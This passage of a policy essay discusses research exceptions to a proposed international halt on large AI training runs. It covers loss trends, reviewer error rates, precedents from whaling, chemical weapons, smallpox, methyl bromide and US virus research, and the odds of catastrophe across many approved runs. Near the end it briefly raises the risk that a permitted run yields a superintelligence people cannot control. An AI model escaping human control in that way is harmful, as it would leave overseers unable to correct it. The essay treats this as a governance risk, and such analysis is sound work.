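Larger runs would account for a factor of 5, and better methods and data for a factor of about 7. If ten times the compute reduced the loss by only 0.05, the same overall fall would be equivalent to about 1,300 times as much compute, and better methods and data would account for a factor of roughly 260. The published loss figures alone are not enough to determine which case is correct.

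OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw points out that the change coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research, after the company had failed to scale up pretraining. On this view, METR's steep line shows two years of ordinary progress arriving within a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart. He adds that the comparison may be flawed because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI made the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

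Loss also doesn't reflect abilities that models gain after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Companies could respond to a limit on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning, which is one reason for the MIRI draft to limit post-training separately.

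Broader measures of capability have not sped up in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the gap could arise because models differ in how well they use a longer output. METR offered this as a hypothesis in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

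If better methods explain most of the recent acceleration, a fixed training limit would soon permit much stronger models, and each approved run might reveal something valuable. If larger runs and catching up explain it, a halt that keeps runs small would stop much of the progress. Companies could mostly settle which explanation is right by publishing the compute used for each model alongside its loss. Davidson proposes a more direct test, in which a company trains a model with this year's methods but last year's compute, then calculates how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it.

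### When reviewers make mistakes

A panel that reviews requests for large training runs could judge most of them correctly and still approve many that it should reject. Suppose an international body receives 100 such requests in a decade. In 20 of them, the research needs a large run and would mainly help safety. In the other 80, a smaller experiment would do, or the team mainly wants a better model. If the panel approves 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, it judges 82 requests correctly, but 16 of the 34 it approves should have been rejected.

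| | Good requests | Bad requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Approved | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Refused | 2 | 64 | 66 |

The panel judges 82 of the 100 requests correctly, yet 16 of its 34 approvals, or 47 per cent, are mistakes. The error rate among approvals is this high because there are four times as many bad requests as good ones. If half of the 100 requests were good, the same panel would approve 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, and only 18 per cent of its approvals would be mistakes.

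The body could therefore improve its record by discouraging weak applications, as the conditions on the Brazilian team would, and by using stricter reviewers. If reviewers approved only 5 per cent of bad requests and still approved 90 per cent of good ones, 4 of their 22 approvals would be mistakes.

Sending every approved request to a second panel with the same error rates would leave about 16 good approvals and 3 bad ones, on average, if the panels made their mistakes independently. But if both consisted of people from the same few companies who believed the same things about AI, the second would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

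In the original example, a strict prohibition would prevent all 16 bad approvals but lose the benefits of the 18 good ones. Allowing exceptions would do more good than harm if the average bad approval did less than 1.125 times (18/16) as much harm as the average good one did good. An unnecessary run with old methods and a well-guarded model might waste only money and a few weeks of chip time, but a run that revealed a much cheaper way to train powerful AI could do enough harm to outweigh all 18 good approvals.

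Nobody knows what the real error rates would be, but the body could measure them before it granted any exceptions. It could take old research proposals for which later work had shown whether a large run was necessary, remove the names and results, and see how often reviewers chose correctly. Reviewers might recognise famous experiments, so it would need obscure ones. It could also send the same new requests to two separate panels. If the panels often disagreed, at least one would be making a lot of mistakes, though they could also agree and both be wrong.

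## How research exceptions have worked in other international prohibitions

Governments have granted exceptions to other prohibitions for decades, while no AI body has a record of doing so. They restrict whaling, chemical weapons, the smallpox virus and ozone-depleting chemicals, but allow exceptions for each, often for research. The United States also stopped funding certain virus experiments for three years but exempted some of them. These exceptions differ in who grants them, what an applicant must prove and how much they allow.

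### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which administers a 1946 convention on whaling, adopted a moratorium on commercial hunting. Article VIII of the convention lets any member government license its own citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and the other conditions, and the whalers may sell the meat. The Commission's Scientific Committee reviews each proposal but can only comment on it.

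Japan at first escaped the whaling moratorium by objecting to it. It withdrew the objection in 1986, after the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. Whalers in this programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which had no end date and yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

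Australia sued in 2010 over Japan's whaling program, JARPA II. According to the official summary of the ruling, the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges had to decide whether the hunt was really for research. They refused to define science, and rejected a four-part definition from one of Australia's experts that included peer review. They accepted that JARPA II involved research in a broad sense, then asked whether its design and conduct were reasonable for achieving Japan's stated aims. This test did not require them to decide whether those aims were important.

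JARPA II failed this test. Its minke target was about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes had much the same aims. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to answer the research questions. The judges found no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales with other methods. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists several such methods, including satellite tags, small tissue samples and underwater microphones.

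Japan also caught far fewer whales than it had planned. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13. Whalers took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan kept the same targets but said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catch, which suggested that the targets had been too high. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives.

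The Court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In late 2015 it started another programme there, with a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. An expert panel of the Commission had found that the plan did not demonstrate a need to kill them. Japan had also just excluded disputes about marine life from the cases it would let the Court hear, so Australia could not simply sue again. In 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

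Article VIII of the whaling convention let Japan decide for itself whether its whaling counted as research, and Japan ran a large hunt that produced little science. It is harder to say whether the exception weakened the moratorium. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium and has hunted commercially for decades without calling it research. Japan might have done the same if the convention had offered no exception. When Japan left the convention, its planned yearly catch fell from more than 600 whales to fewer than 400, and its Antarctic hunt ended.

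The Court's test would suit requests for compute, because a panel can compare what a team asked for with what it used and published. If a team received permission for 5 x 10^25 FLOP but stopped after using a tenth of that and said it had its answer, reviewers should be suspicious of its next request.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its strictest rules cover "Schedule 1" chemicals, which include the nerve agents sarin and VX. Governments still want small amounts to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, and one chemical on the list, a form of nitrogen mustard, is also a cancer drug.

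The Chemical Weapons Convention allows Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. A state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and acquire at most one tonne a year. For comparison, members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

The rules also limit equipment, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state must normally confine its production to a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and production lines may not run continuously. Exceeding the one-tonne limit there would take many batches, giving inspectors more chances to notice. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year.

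Each government approves its own facilities, and no international panel decides whether a project is worthwhile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the quantities. States must report what each facility made last year and what it plans to make next year, and must give 180 days' notice before opening a new one. Inspectors visit the facilities and can install monitoring instruments. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records one such visit, to the British facility at Porton Down.

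States sometimes submit their chemical declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 24 states declared planned work with Schedule 1 chemicals for 2026, three of them after the deadline. Of the 90 states that reported relevant chemical activities of any kind for 2024, 21 did so late.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had much worse failures than late paperwork. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. By July 2025 the OPCW (2025) had "no doubt" that Syria's former authorities had continuously tried to mislead inspectors about the size of their programme. Britain blames Russia for the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury with the nerve agent Novichok, but Russia denies responsibility.

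Neither Syria nor Russia is among the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. The best-known violations seem to have come from hidden work rather than from declared laboratories that grew too large. A ban without exceptions would not have stopped a government willing to lie about its whole programme, and it would have made testing antidotes harder for everyone else.

The exception still has weak points. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare what they make or admit inspectors, though 100 grams of a nerve agent contains thousands of lethal doses. Chemists who make small amounts to test masks also learn skills that would help them make more, and inspectors cannot measure that expertise the way they can weigh chemicals.

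### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or gave them up. Two official collections remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at the VECTOR institute in Siberia. The arrangement is based on resolutions of the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, rather than on a dedicated treaty.

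Since 1999 an international committee has overseen all research with live variola virus, which causes smallpox. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee also oversees safety inspections of the two laboratories that hold the virus and the distribution of its DNA to other researchers. A scientific subcommittee reviews whether proposed work serves public health and needs the live virus. The rules limit where the virus may be kept but set no maximum number of experiments.

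Researchers have used the two official collections of smallpox virus to test vaccines and drugs, including tecovirimat, an antiviral that the United States approved in 2018. Neither of the laboratories that hold the collections has had a known escape of the virus since they became the only official holders.

WHO's experts first planned to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus by the end of 1993. Governments moved the date to 1995, then 1999, then 2002, and then stopped setting one. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the virus and planned another review for 2029 or sooner. Research has also tended to continue once approved. WHO reported that every live-virus proposal approved for 2013–14 was a request to extend existing work.

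Governments sometimes resisted. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* reports that in 2005 they reacted with "grave concern" to American plans to genetically engineer the smallpox virus. But the two countries that hold the virus keep it until the World Health Assembly agrees to destroy it, so disagreement in the Assembly favours them.

Destruction would also achieve less now than in 1993. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. Official inspections of the two collections could not have found it. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. WHO told governments in 2019 that people could create smallpox with public information and common laboratory procedures. Because smallpox could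 come from other sources, drugs matter more than they did and the two collections matter less. Governments in the 1990s could not have known this would happen, and people still dispute whether they were right to delay destruction.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has nearly ended the production of many chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments can ask for "essential use" exemptions if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on a chemical and no feasible alternative exists. These exemptions allowed manufacturers to keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years.

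Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, has a similar exemption for "critical uses". Richer countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. To get an exemption, a government must show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market, that no alternative is technically and economically feasible, and that existing stocks cannot meet the need. The government must also support research into alternatives.

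Under the Montreal Protocol, an expert committee examines each request for a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) describes how the committee's members disclose their interests, question the applicant and try to reach a consensus. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller one or nothing. All the protocol's members then decide together. An approval covers a particular use, a number of tonnes and a single year, and the country must afterwards account for what it used.

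These are the amounts that governments approved, in tonnes:

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,863 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.85 |

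The figure rose in 2015 only because the ban began to apply to developing countries, which then needed their own exemptions. The last approval let Canada treat young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, Canada had committed not to ask again for 2026, and the panel received no new requests that year.

The early approvals were generous, and more than four-fifths of all the tonnage ever approved was for the first five years. For 2005, governments granted 86 per cent of the amount requested, and about 60 per cent of the amount granted went to the United States. Exemptions were meant only for what stocks could not supply, but private American companies had held nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock the year before, more than the country's exemption of 9,553 tonnes. The companies did not have to sell this gas to the farmers who needed it. The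 Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some governments and environmental groups resisted the exemptions, while chemical companies said they could not foresee substitutes for every use.

The critical-use exemption slowed the ban on methyl bromide considerably at first, then shrank almost every year. A second exemption, for fumigating goods for quarantine or just before shipment, has not shrunk. Countries may use any amount of the gas for these purposes without asking the other members. In 2024, 39 countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way, roughly 2,800 times Canada's last critical use.

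The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) finds several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment that work at least as well as methyl bromide. It also warns that methyl bromide levels in the atmosphere have stopped falling, that surveys have found unreported uses, and that studies from China describe unexplained emissions of about 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Officials can find it hard to tell the categories of use apart. Sri Lanka appeared to have broken the ban in 2024 until it reclassified its methyl bromide as quarantine use. Argentina reported consumption above its limit of zero for 2025 and had not explained it by August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

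This is the closest to a controlled comparison in any of these cases, because the gas and the treaty are the same. It is imperfect because importing countries often insist on fumigation, which makes some quarantine uses harder to replace than farm uses.

The protocol has a third, indefinite exemption for laboratory work, which has caused little trouble. Japan's laboratories accounted for 7.9 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2025, adjusted for its effect on ozone, compared with national consumption of about 75,000 tonnes before the phase-out. A permanent research exception is easy to manage when research needs only a ten-thousandth of what industry used. The large training runs that need exceptions during a halt would not be such a small fraction of industry's earlier use.

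### Virus experiments in the United States

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. Steenhuysen (2017) reported in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* that the decision followed safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories. ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness, said the pause would give the government time to assess the research and write a new policy. The pause was a national measure and did not apply to private money.

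The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, with no limit on the number of exemptions. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The rule may have been too broad, which would make exempting nearly half the projects less lax than it looks. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS easily, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines adapted the virus to mice, and this counted as making it more dangerous to mammals. Officials probably exempted such work more to correct the definition than because of pressure.

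NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing especially risky experiments before funding them. ASPR's *Research Reviews* records that the review group examined only four projects while the framework was active. Two had received funding before the pause, but the money had to go to other research until the pause ended.

Four is a small number for about seven years. Perhaps few scientists proposed such experiments, but the group saw only what funding agencies chose to send it. NIH, for instance, decided that an EcoHealth Alliance project on bat coronaviruses, conducted partly in Wuhan, fell outside the rules. It told the researchers to stop and report if their hybrid viruses grew much faster than the originals. In 2021 NIH said that one hybrid had made mice sicker than the original virus did and that EcoHealth had failed to report this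 promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the project's viruses were too distant from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. In this case, the agency that funded the work also made the important decision about whether it needed review at all.

A broader replacement policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Universities had already prepared for the original version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, Trump accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. The order cut off federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in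 countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for it in the United States until the new policy was ready. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, welcomed parts of the order but thought it also threatened research that protects people from pandemics.

One president could quickly reverse the rules. Under an international agreement, reversing them would require the consent of other governments, which would protect a strict rule but also make a bad one harder to fix.

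### Which rules seem to matter

Methyl bromide has two rows in this table because its two exemptions turned out so differently.

| Exception | Who grants it | Test | Limit | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | Each government | "For purposes of scientific research" | None in the convention | Scientific Committee comments on plans | Thousands of whales killed, and a court ruling after more than eight years of JARPA II |
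| Schedule 1 chemicals | Each government | Four permitted purposes | One tonne per state, small equipment | Declarations and inspections | Known violations came mainly from hidden programmes |
| Live smallpox virus | WHO committee, under the Assembly | Public health need for the live virus | Two laboratories | Inspections | No known escape from either, destruction postponed since 1993 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All members together | No feasible alternative | Tonnes per use, for one year | Expert review and yearly accounts | From 16,050 tonnes to none in 21 years |
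| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | Each government | Type of use | None | Yearly reports | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| US virus experiments, 2014–17 | Head of the funding agency | Urgent need for health or security | None | Agency's own supervision | 10 of 21 projects exempted |

Collective approval appears to help, but an exception can work without it, as in the ban on chemical weapons. Each government approves its own nerve-agent laboratory, and other states can tolerate this because the amounts are limited to small quantities that inspectors can check. The exceptions for whaling and quarantine fumigation have no such limit, so other members have to trust the government's description of its purpose.

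Openness was not enough to control whaling under the research exception. Japan reported its permits and catches, and the International Court of Justice found that it had followed the procedure for submitting its plans. Other countries could see that the programme was not meeting its own research aims, but the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee had no power to refuse the permits.

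Time limits on exceptions worked when permission ended automatically, but did little when the same officials could keep moving the deadline. A country that wanted methyl bromide had to make its case again each year, and it got none if the members could not agree. The smallpox virus, by contrast, is kept if governments cannot agree to destroy it.

The MIRI draft provides for inspectors and lets either the United States or China refuse an exception, but it sets no yearly total or expiry date for exceptions. Negotiators could add both by approving, say, 10^26 FLOP for all exceptions in a given year. The Brazilian team's 5.7 x 10^25 would use more than half of this, so officials would have to compare its request with others and could refuse a decent project without calling it bad. Officials might come to treat the total as an amount to use up. Lowering it each year unless members voted otherwise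 would help prevent this.

A yearly limit on total compute alone would still let one team use the whole amount in a single run. The chemical weapons rules avoid a similar problem by limiting the size of reaction vessels as well as the tonnage. For AI, negotiators could limit the size of each run and the number of connected chips. If a cluster took 90 days to finish the largest permitted run, its operators would need another 90 days to double the run in secret.

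Under the test for critical uses, a country was also supposed to use its existing stocks of methyl bromide before asking for more. A similar rule about existing AI models could be useful, but the American stockpiles suggest that someone would have to enforce it.

### What the cases cannot show

Five cases are too few to separate the effect of these rules from the effects of everything else that differed. Farmers found substitutes for methyl bromide, and demand for whale meat in Japan had collapsed long before 2019. Chemical weapons are of limited use to a modern army. Governments may accept tight exceptions mainly where they have little to lose, and the prohibitions may have succeeded partly for that same reason. Governments would give up a much greater advantage by halting frontier AI.

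The exception in the Biological Weapons Convention failed more seriously than the one for whaling. The convention allows work with dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and ran a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that officially made civilian medicines.

None of the five is a strict prohibition either, so they cannot show what would have happened without exceptions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes closer to one. It forbids every nuclear explosion, including those for science or engineering. Although the treaty has never entered into force, only India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed it, announced nuclear explosions between its signing and 2025. Weapons scientists turned to computer simulations and to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.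 But they already had data from about 2,000 earlier tests, while AI researchers have no data on a superintelligence.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Farmers can use a tonne of methyl bromide only once, but people can copy a trained model and run it any number of times, which a limit on FLOP does not prevent. Smallpox is a closer comparison because the virus multiplies and people can now rebuild it from published information. Even so, a thief would need a laboratory and considerable skill to use the stolen virus, but only suitable chips to use a stolen model.

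A large training run can reveal cheaper training methods that other countries could copy. Work on nerve agents has the same problem on a smaller scale, but whaling for research did not make other countries better at whaling.

Most of these bans also left time to correct mistakes. Methyl bromide breaks down in the atmosphere within a year or so, so governments could approve more than 50,000 tonnes in five years, see that this was too much, and tighten the rules. When the Court stopped JARPA II after eight years, there were still plenty of minke whales. If a permitted run produced a superintelligence that people could not control, it might be too late for anyone to tighten the rules.

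An AI body could not rely on a good record to tell it whether its reviewers were careful enough. Suppose that each approved run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and that the body approved 30 runs a year for 20 years. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45 per cent

Yet there would be a 95 per cent chance (0.999^50) that the first 50 runs all went well, and officials would probably take that success as evidence that the system worked. The risk would be far lower for a run like the Brazilian team's. The older bans are a reasonable guide to requests of that kind, but they help very little in judging a run that would produce a model stronger than any before it.
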